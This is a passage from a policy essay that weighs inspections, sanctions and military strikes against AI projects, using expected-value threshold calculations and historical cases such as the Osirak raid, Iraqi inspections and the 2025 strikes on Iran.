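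The control of nuclear technology is the closest precedent for a ban on AI research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the materials for nuclear weapons and made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 but kept the secrecy rule. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A ban on AI research would need comparable control over ideas, and many more people can do AI research than can design a hydrogen bomb.

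Export controls have a similar history. When the law behind them lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep them in force, and presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The US government has since applied these controls to AI chips and, in June 2026, to two Anthropic models.

Restrictions can also let some states keep a technology that others are forbidden to have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised only five nuclear-armed states, which promised to work towards disarmament. The treaty was to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and all five still have nuclear weapons. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid". MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the United States and China,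 although those two countries would at first have far more say than other members over its enforcement.

Some writers worry that coercive enforcement would concentrate power over AI. The programmer Jeremy Howard argued in a 2023 essay that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access to them. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, favours making society more resilient over limiting who may have powerful AI, partly because such limits would leave it under the control of a few. Enforcement powers may also pass to worse leaders than those who first took them. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. However, the more pessimistic panellists attributed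 this risk to AI itself making surveillance and repression easier. Leaving AI unregulated therefore also carries risks for liberty.

An expiry date on a coercive power helps only if legislators are willing to let the power expire, and the historical record is mixed. American rationing ended soon after the Second World War. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but by then intelligence agencies had spent years collecting them under a supposedly temporary power from 2001.

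It is unclear what would have to happen before a ban on AI development could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts as a simple step towards agreeing when development could safely resume, but expects that a survey today would yield contradictory answers and no clear majority. The paper expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent. However, the risks might never become apparent if a ban worked, and would not if they had never existed. In both cases, the ban's supporters could keep saying that it was too early to lift it.

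This objection counts against inspection as well as force. In one respect it counts more heavily against inspection, because an inspectorate is a permanent institution with staff, secrets and a budget to defend, whereas an air strike is over in a night. But relying on force would not avoid the problem, since a state that was always ready to strike would also need permanent surveillance of its rivals.

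### What the replies can justify

One reply is that doing nothing also depends on an estimate. A government that lets companies build ever more capable AI is acting as though the danger were small enough to accept. A reader's comment below the 2024 essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting development is unnecessary and likely to make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also asks why policies should have to be useful if the risk is negligible but don't have to be useful if it is high.

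Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the state needs a special justification for coercing people but not for leaving them alone. But a company that might lose control of a superintelligence exposes everyone else to that danger without their consent, and they could reasonably demand a justification from it too. This is a good argument for inspection, which would produce evidence that both sides lack. It is a much weaker argument for a military strike, which would also impose deadly risks on people who never agreed to them, and might rest on intelligence as mistaken as that behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

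Another reader's comment strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Policymakers need a baseline to work out how much a measure would reduce the risk. With climate change, they can use a world in which nobody cuts emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasting on the narrower ground that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people check who keeps getting AI progress right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, and the group's median predictions on tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of such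 milestones. A government could sensibly use them to decide when inspections should begin, but a year of good predictions about test scores is a very weak justification for starting a war.

Lawyers have replied with an argument that needs no precise probability. Under the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when harm may be serious and irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They claim only that the risk is not zero and the harm would be immense, not that extinction is likely.

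Even if courts accepted the case for precaution, it would not settle how much precaution is enough. Almost any technology has some non-zero chance of causing disaster, so governments would still need to separate serious dangers from fanciful ones. If extinction is bad enough, any probability of it can seem to justify any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

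The precautionary principle does support inspection, reporting duties and safety tests, which a state can impose on its own companies without waiting for proof. But a duty to regulate domestic developers does not give a state the right to bomb foreign ones. The best-known version of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, refers to "cost-effective measures", and war would rarely be cost-effective. War is also a serious and irreversible harm, so a cautious government would need to take precautions against it too.

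The last reply is that disagreement among experts does not make the risk small. LeCun's estimate of zero is as much a guess as Yampolskiy's 99%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who think the warnings are probably unfounded should take them seriously. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likens ignoring them to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol before reaching it.

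This reply is persuasive when the coercion is limited to inspection. The superforecasters of 2022 were among the least worried people in any of these surveys, yet their median estimate was still about a 1 in 260 chance of everyone dying by 2100, which is ample reason to inspect AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust that figure either, but they cannot show that the true probability is lower. Inspection also passes their own test, because checking whether a company can control its most capable systems is worthwhile even if extinction is impossible.

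A strike fails that test because it would kill people for nothing if the risk is negligible. Its supporters would have to show that the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is wrong and that something like the concerned group's 20% is right, and months of debate between informed people did not show this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence could in principle change their view. The most useful evidence would probably be the laboratories' records of what their systems did when developers tried to control them, and inspectors are best placed to collect it.

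## What probability of catastrophe each measure would require

The threshold probability for a coercive measure is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. To work out the threshold for bombing a data centre, a government would need to estimate how much of the danger the strike would remove and how likely it was to start a war. Without those estimates, the government could not tell whether the strike was justified, even if everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 20%. Most arguments for coercion rely on some comparison of this kind, at least implicitly, though people who think some acts are wrong whatever their expected consequences would not accept it as a justification.

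### Calculating the threshold

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure.
- *r* is the risk reduction, the share of that probability the measure would remove.
- *L* is the loss in a catastrophe.
- *C* is the measure's certain cost, including any benefits of AI that people lose or get later.
- *q* is the probability that the measure starts a war.
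- *W* is the loss in that war.

The measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by *p* × *r*, so its expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*. Its expected cost is *C* + *q* × *W*. The benefit exceeds the cost only if

*p* > (*C* + *q* × *W*) / (*r* × *L*)

and the right-hand side is the threshold.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a war would kill 1 billion, and *C* is zero. A strike would remove a fifth of the risk of catastrophe but have a 2% chance of starting a war. The strike would therefore cause 20 million expected deaths (0.02 × 1 billion). If catastrophe were otherwise certain, it would also prevent 1.6 billion expected deaths (0.2 × 8 billion). The threshold probability of catastrophe is 20 million divided by 1.6 billion, or 1.25%.

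The table shows how the threshold changes with other inputs. These inputs are all illustrative, since past strikes and inspections are only a rough guide to *r* and *q*.

| Measure | Risk reduction (*r*) | Chance of war (*q*) | Deaths in the war (*W*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a project far ahead of all others | 0.2 | 2% | 1 billion | 1.25% |
| Strike on one of several projects, in a nuclear-armed state | 0.05 | 20% | 1 billion | 50% |
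| The same strike, with a worse war | 0.05 | 20% | 2 billion | No probability is enough |
| Inspection | 0.05 | 0.01% | 1 billion | 0.025% |

Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is nearly five times the inspection's threshold. The second strike's threshold is 40 times the first's, although both strikes involve bombing a data centre to prevent the same catastrophe. Three people who put *p* at 2%, 10% and 40% would all accept the first strike and reject the second. Agreeing on a value of *p* within that range would not change their decisions, but finding out whether the target would retaliate might change all three.

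In the invented race where bombing one project removed only a fortieth of the total risk, *r* is 0.025, so the strike would require *p* to exceed 10% even if the chance of war were 2%. If losing a careful project made *r* negative, a higher *p* would make the strike worse, because the strike would increase the risk in proportion to *p*.

The formula somewhat understates the case for a strike when catastrophe is very likely, because it counts everyone killed in the war as an extra loss, even though the catastrophe might have killed many of them anyway. If we leave out those deaths and assume that a war would not change the chance of catastrophe, the threshold for the second strike falls from 50% to about 34%. With 2 billion war deaths, the same strike would require about 51%, whereas under the simple formula no probability would justify it. The correction makes almost no difference to the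 first strike. It matters less if the catastrophe is decades away, because the people killed in the war would have had those decades to live.

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky hardly needs an exact figure for *p*. If *p* is close to 100%, even the simple formula allows a 20% chance of killing a billion people, provided the strike removes more than 2.5% of the risk. But a strike that only drove the work into hiding might remove less than that, and estimating *p* doesn't tell us how much it would remove.

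### Counting the benefits of AI

Setting *C* to zero understates the downside of coercion, because superintelligence might cure diseases and make people far richer. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, thinks these benefits make an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk. His argument would be convincing if regulation meant giving up the benefits, but an inspection might only delay them slightly.

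Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore increase their life expectancy unless it had a more than 97% chance of killing everyone.

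The threshold formula gives the same result. Each person would lose 1,400 expected years in a catastrophe and 1,360 under a permanent ban, since everyone would still have the original 40. Dividing 1,360 by 1,400 gives 97%. On these assumptions, even a perfectly effective ban that never caused a war would be justified only if catastrophe was nearly certain. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to each person's life, the threshold would be 33%.

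Few supporters of a ban want it to be permanent, and a temporary delay sacrifices much less. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, the optimal delay in his models usually ranges from zero to several years. It is much longer if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. He also notes that the calculations alone do not imply any particular policy.

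His figure of 170,000 deaths a day can be used to estimate roughly how many lives a delay might lose. If we assume, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a strike that delayed it by a year would lead to about 62 million deaths, three times the 20 million expected from war in the first example. This would raise the strike's threshold from 1.25% to about 5.1%. An inspection that held up development by a week would lead to 1.2 million deaths, raising its threshold from 0.025% to about 0.32%. That is above the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, so how long inspectors hold up a project could matter more than the tiny chance that they start a war. These death tolls are upper limits, because cures would take time to reach everyone and the delay would cause no extra deaths if superintelligence was going to kill people anyway.

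In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom has reduced people's interests to how long and how well they live. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a strong objection to risking other people's lives, but it would also apply to a government that risked nuclear war by bombing a data centre.

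Some calculations in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) give much lower acceptable risks than Bostrom's. In the paper, a benevolent planner chooses between ordinary economic growth of 1.75% a year and AI that brings much faster growth but might kill everyone at once. The largest risk the planner should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent with a number that is higher when the value falls faster. If AI brings growth of 30% a year and the discount rate on future welfare is 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction when this number is 1, about 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2.

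The sharp drop occurs because, when the number is above 1, as most of the estimates they cite suggest, no amount of wealth can raise welfare past a fixed ceiling. Rich people then have little to gain from growing richer and a lot to lose by dying. Bostrom's threshold is much higher mainly because his model treats AI as a source of extra centuries of life, while Growiec and Prettner value it only for the consumption it makes possible. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life therefore has reason to accept a ban at a far lower probability of catastrophe.

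### Comparing a strike with the next milder measure

A strike can pass this test and still be the wrong choice, because the formula compares it only with doing nothing. In *Decision Theory and the War in Iraq*, Posner (2007) described rational decision-making as comparing the alternatives and choosing the one whose expected benefits most exceed its expected costs. If inspections and sanctions would remove most of the danger, the case for a strike depends on how much more it would remove. The strike's threshold probability is then its extra expected cost divided by the product of the extra risk reduction and *L*.

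Suppose that a package of inspections and sanctions would remove 15% of the risk, with a 0.1% chance of war. The first strike in the table would remove 20%, with a 2% chance of war. Choosing the strike instead would remove an extra 5% of the risk and add 1.9 percentage points to the chance of war. In expectation, the added chance of war would kill 19 million people, while the extra reduction in risk would save 400 million if catastrophe were otherwise certain. The strike's threshold is now 4.75%, almost four times as high as before.

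At a 3% probability of catastrophe, the strike would in expectation save 48 million lives and cause 20 million deaths, a net gain of 28 million lives. Inspections and sanctions would save 36 million lives and cause 1 million deaths, a net gain of 35 million. A government that considered only the strike would conclude that it should bomb the data centre, although inspections and sanctions would save more lives on balance. If they removed as much risk as the strike, no probability of catastrophe would justify bombing.

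Three years earlier, Posner, then a federal judge, had used expected costs to argue in *Preventive War* (Posner, 2004) that a country could rationally start a war to prevent an attack that was not imminent. He accepted that the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq showed how hard it is to judge a distant threat, but he did not find this a compelling argument against preventive war.

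*Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (Healy, 2004) quotes Posner's example of an adversary with a 50% chance of launching an attack that would cost its victim 100. The expected cost is 50, but the victim could reduce it to 20 by other means. A preventive war that removed the danger completely would therefore save the remaining 20 plus the cost of those other means, rather than the full 50.

Healy, a sociologist, thought it absurd to put invented numbers on such a decision. In *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004), he also discusses the worry that an adversary might make the same calculation and attack first. A state that announced a threshold for bombing AI projects could increase the chance of war before it had bombed anything. A fair estimate of *q* would have to include that danger.

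Choosing the mildest adequate measure also makes sense to people who reject this kind of arithmetic. According to Druzin and colleagues, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators facing a risk of catastrophe choose the least costly way of achieving their aim, rather than weigh costs against benefits. A strike would rarely meet that standard if an inspection could achieve the same aim.

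The comparison changes once the milder measures have failed. If a state has turned inspectors away and lived through years of sanctions, continuing the sanctions may remove no further risk, in which case the strike's threshold returns to 1.25%. A government that skipped sanctions under Article XII's exception for "time-sensitive situations" would be acting as though sanctions had already failed.

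### Counting future generations

If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, and people who count those missing lives as part of the loss get a much larger *L*. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, reports Bostrom's 2013 calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies a loss of at least 10^16 lives, more than a million times the present population.

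With so many lives at stake, the threshold falls from 1.25% to one in 100 million for the first strike and from 50% to one in 2.5 million for the second. If the other quantities stay the same, both thresholds approach zero as *L* grows without limit.

The reasoning does not depend on futuristic assumptions. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, a post defending the view that the long-term future deserves great weight, points out that trillions of people would still be born if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. With 8 trillion lives at stake, the two strikes would require catastrophe probabilities of 0.00125% and 0.05%. The post argues that a person's date of birth is as morally irrelevant as their race or sex, and that future people deserve special concern because they cannot vote or otherwise defend themselves.

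Even a more modest concern for the future greatly increases how much spending is justified. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports results from the economist Charles Jones on how much a society should spend to reduce the risk from AI. If spending could remove only 20% of the risk, people who cared just about their own survival over the next ten years should spend 5.9% of GDP on it. If they also valued the lives of their children and grandchildren, Klement puts the figure at 29.5%.

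The main objection is that a large enough future would justify almost anything. In 2016 Häggström imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany was building a doomsday weapon and had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström worried that a president who took Bostrom's argument literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. A comment on *Is existential risk a useless category* quotes the passage.

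The calculation favours the attack only because it includes future generations. Counting just the 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than Germany's roughly 84 million inhabitants. With 10^16 lives at stake, it amounts to 10 billion. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar makes the same complaint about the AI debate, accusing Bostrom and Yudkowsky of excusing massive suffering today because it looks insignificant beside a vast future.

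*Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"* replies that every theory that judges acts by their consequences faces such cases. It adds that people who care about future generations need not be utilitarians and usually give high priority to peace and disarmament. This is a fair defence of their character, but it does not help a government using the formula to decide whether to attack.

A better reply is that war can also destroy the future. Häggström suggested that annihilating Germany would raise the existential risk from nuclear war by more than one in a million, so the attack would add more existential risk than it removed. He doubted that world leaders could be trusted to see this, and concluded that some acts are forbidden however much future value is at stake.

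In the formula, this means *W* grows with *L*. Suppose a war has probability *e* of permanently ending humanity's future. When the future is very large, *W* is roughly *e* × *L*, and *L* cancels out. If *C* is still zero, the threshold stops falling at *q* × *e* / *r*.

How low that is depends on *e*, and estimates vary. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years at around 0.01%, and gives a range of estimates from 0.005% to 1%. These figures allow for the possibility that there is no nuclear war, so if the chance of one is 20%, then *e* is 0.05% on the central estimate and 5% on the highest.

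| Strike | Threshold counting only people now alive | Threshold with a vast future, *e* = 0.05% | Threshold with a vast future, *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2, *q* = 2% | 1.25% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| *r* = 0.05, *q* = 20% | 50% | 0.2% | 20% |

Counting future generations therefore still makes force easier to justify, unless the chance that a war ends humanity's future is at least one in eight, the share of the population it kills in these examples. But the required probability of catastrophe no longer approaches zero, and it is still 40 times as high for the second strike as for the first.

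Some experts would set *e* very low. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* argues that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* replies to arguments of this kind that most of the existential danger is indirect. A nuclear war could wreck international cooperation, lead to the release of biological weapons, or leave terrible regimes permanently in charge. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* treats war between major powers as something that affects several other existential risks, including AI. Governments that had just fought over data centres might refuse each other's inspectors and rush to build military AI, in which case the strike would have reduced the original danger less than its planners expected.

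The future also affects *C*. A delay of a few years is trivial beside a future of millions of years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), whose lead author was Hendrycks, compares the loss of a galaxy, which accelerationists attribute to a year's delay, with the loss of the cosmos that extinction could bring. But a temporary ban might never end. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with an enforcement apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. If a measure that removed 5% of the risk had a 1% chance of causing something as bad as extinction, it would be justified only if *p* were above 20%, whether it was an inspection regime or a strike.

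### The thresholds people have named

Hardly anyone who argues about coercion has said what probability of catastrophe would justify it, and Yudkowsky didn't in his *TIME* article. In 2026, Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, and John Alioto debated whether the article's policy would be bad given a "high" probability of doom, which could mean 10% or 90%.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have come closest to stating the required probability. They consider a 10% chance of extinction enough to justify their agreement, but do not present it as the minimum. They list the agreement's drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI and of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarianism, but they do not estimate the size of these drawbacks or the chance of war.

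A 10% probability of catastrophe could easily justify the agreement as a whole. If a global halt removed 80% of the risk and had a 5% chance of causing a war that killed a billion people, the probability needed to justify it would be about 0.8%, leaving aside the benefits of AI. But 10% would not justify a strike that removed 5% of the risk and had a 20% chance of causing that war. Governments could therefore have good reason to sign the agreement but not to carry out a particular strike under it.

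Other published figures concern when to build AI or how much to spend on safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, and suggests a threshold of less than 0.001% per century. This is a standard for developers, and a project's slightly exceeding it would not by itself justify bombing the project.

Jones argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify measures with a large economic cost. He reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of losing it is worth $100,000, more than the roughly $86,000 that the American economy produces per person each year (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He compares this with the pandemic, when, he estimates, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to slow the virus. His argument supports heavy spending on safety at probabilities many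 experts accept, but it does not extend to a strike, which could kill people as well as cost money.

Physicists had a similar debate about whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers requiring the annual probability to be far below 10^-15, but notes that this might be too strict under some ways of weighing costs and benefits. The collider's builders could meet a very strict standard by using well-tested physics. AI developers have nothing comparable, so a limit that low would in practice forbid superintelligence. Governments would still have to decide how far they would go to enforce it.

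## Whether inspections, sanctions and strikes have worked, and what they set off

Nobody has yet bombed an AI project to prevent a catastrophe, but governments have inspected, sanctioned and bombed one another's nuclear programmes for decades. That history is the best evidence available on how much of a danger a measure removes and how likely the measure is to start a war, the two inputs that determine most of the thresholds.

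### What inspectors found and missed

During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly visited Iraq but missed a secret weapons programme that came to employ thousands of people. In practice, they checked only the materials and sites that Iraq had declared. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter writes that the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar persuaded Saddam Hussein to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and "learn how to deceive them".

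After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept inspectors who could go anywhere, demand documents and destroy what they found. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, an official American study, reported that the air campaign began with two nuclear targets on its list, and that inspectors later uncovered more than 20 sites. Iraq resisted the inspectors. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots to keep a team away from lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium, which makes it usable in a bomb. In September officials held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents on weapon design. But by 1998 the IAEA had removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and saw no sign that Iraq could still make more. A separate UN commission had overseen the destruction of 48 missiles and more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

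Even these inspectors took four years to establish that Iraq had made biological weapons. Iraq admitted to the programme in July 1995, after they confronted it with evidence. It disclosed much more in August, after the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons industry. They also could not prove that nothing remained. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that no longer existed, so inspections can disarm a country without convincing its enemies that it has been disarmed.

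Inspections can also lead to force when a country obstructs them. In January 1993, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for not fully cooperating with inspectors, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In December 1998, after another dispute over access, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back in for almost four years.

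In the earlier example, a 0.01% chance of a war that killed a billion people put an inspection's threshold at 0.025%. If other governments would bomb a state that refused inspection, and this raised the chance of such a war to 1%, the threshold would rise to 2.5%. Iraq in the 1990s was too weak for the strikes to lead to a war that deadly, but strikes on a nuclear-armed state that turned inspectors away might.

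The IAEA's experience in Iran was similar. An Iranian opposition group exposed the secret Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Iran acknowledged another, near Qom, only in 2009. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran gave inspectors much wider access and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but the United States left in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond those limits and cut back the inspectors' access.

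Despite those cuts, the IAEA still had a precise estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium in June 2025 (440.9 kilograms), according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors are evidently good at measuring what a state shows them, but much worse at finding what it hides unless they have powers like those they had in Iraq after 1991. They also can't stop governments from leaving an agreement.

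### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues. Its third edition, published in 2007, covers 204 cases since the First World War. Hufbauer and colleagues give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count 9 or more as a success, so a success needs at least a 3 on both.

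By this measure sanctions succeeded in 34% of cases. They worked about half the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, but in only 31% of attempts to weaken a country's military and 30% of attempts to win another major policy change. Giving up superintelligence would be a major change for any state that wanted it, so the 30% and 31% figures are the relevant ones.

The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1997 that even these rates were far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, less than 5% of all cases. He thought that force had settled 18 of the others, and that in the rest the target had made no real concession, the dispute was only about trade, or the outcome was unclear. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that governments rarely rely on sanctions alone and that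 Pape gave sanctions no credit for helping.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A coalition could reasonably use the 30% figure to judge whether sanctions would add to the pressure on a state that is also negotiating, but Pape's figure is a better guide to whether sanctions could replace an air strike.

Both may underrate sanctions, because when the threat of sanctions works, they are never imposed. The TIES dataset, which covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, includes threats for this reason. Nicholas Miller argued in a 2014 article in *International Organization* that the prospect of American sanctions has kept countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. If he is right, most governments that end up under sanctions had already decided to put up with them. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret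 talks, while North Korea built an arsenal in spite of them. China is much less dependent on other countries' goodwill than either.

Sanctions also kill people. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions cause about 564,000 deaths a year (uncertainty range 368,000 to 761,000), similar to the toll of armed conflict. About half of the dead were children under five. The researchers found no clear effect from UN sanctions.

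Governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, and although the study used several methods to allow for this, no statistical method can do so completely. Earlier estimates have been badly wrong. A survey in the late 1990s suggested that child mortality in Iraq had doubled under sanctions, but Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the survey. Still, if the *Lancet* figure is even roughly right, broad sanctions do large and fairly certain harm, which the threshold calculations left out by setting *C* to zero. Controls on AI chips would do much less harm than an embargo that disrupts supplies of food and medicine.

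Few sanctions have led to war, but the American oil embargo on Japan did. It cut off most of Japan's supply in the summer of 1941. Japan's leaders saw their reserves running down, concluded that they would only get weaker, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A government that believed its future depended on advanced chips might reason the same way about a chip embargo.

### The strike on Osirak

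On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. The raid took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraqi scientists' later accounts make it unlikely that the raid kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons by 1990, contrary to Yudkowsky's suggestion.

A bomb needs at least five kilograms of plutonium. The estimates Reiter collected of how much Iraq's reactor could have made in a year ranged from about one kilogram (the CIA) to eight (Israel). Iraq's own estimate was two. French technicians worked at the site every day, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries as soon as it noticed this.

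After the raid, Saddam released Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. The programme continued in secret, switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, and grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine for enriching uranium) and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

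Jeremy Tamsett, who has made the most careful case for the raid, argues that it forced Iraq onto this harder route, and that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 proves the raid worked. Reiter replies that Iraq had not solved several weapon design problems, which would have delayed a bomb made with either material.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a conclusion between these. She found that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A USC Dornsife article quotes her calling the effort before the attack "both directionless and disorganized".

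Some of the growth might have happened without the raid, since Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and that was reason enough to want a bomb. But the raid clearly gave Saddam another reason, and it drove the work away from the one place where French technicians could watch it. In the threshold formula, the raid's risk reduction may have been slightly positive in the short run and negative in the long run.

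### What other attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps analysed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

One example is the Allied campaign against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that Germany's nuclear programme relied on. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. A year later, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set production back by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move the heavy water out of the country.

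*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) lists only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. The al-Kibar attack is the clearest success in the dataset, because Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at a single site and depended on foreign help, and France refused to assist Iraq again after the 1981 attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that Iran had spread its programme over many sites and had enough skilled people to rebuild.

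They also found that the strikes that caused the most delay came long before the target was close to having a bomb. The evidence of danger and the legal case for force are both weakest at that stage.

Neither Iraq nor Syria responded to these raids by starting a war with Israel. But attackers choose their targets. American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and India's government considered attacking Pakistan's Kahuta plant in the 1980s. According to Fuhrmann, the United States held back partly because of the likely military consequences, and India partly because it feared international condemnation. If states mostly bomb targets that cannot hit back, the Iraqi and Syrian cases are weak evidence of how a stronger target would respond.

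Fear of retaliation does not always stop states from attacking nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined attacks and near-attacks between 1941 and 2000 and found little evidence that it deterred states. Those that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences. Governments also seem increasingly willing to attack. Horschig's *Replication Data for*, a more recent study of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023, describes an overall rising trend.

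### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

Before the attack, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. Afterwards they put it at nine to twelve, according to the news agency JNS (2026), so the strikes had added about six months. The United States and Israel began a second, much larger war on 28 February 2026. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that May that the estimate had not changed after two months of that war. The second campaign focused on conventional military targets, although Israel also hit several important nuclear sites.

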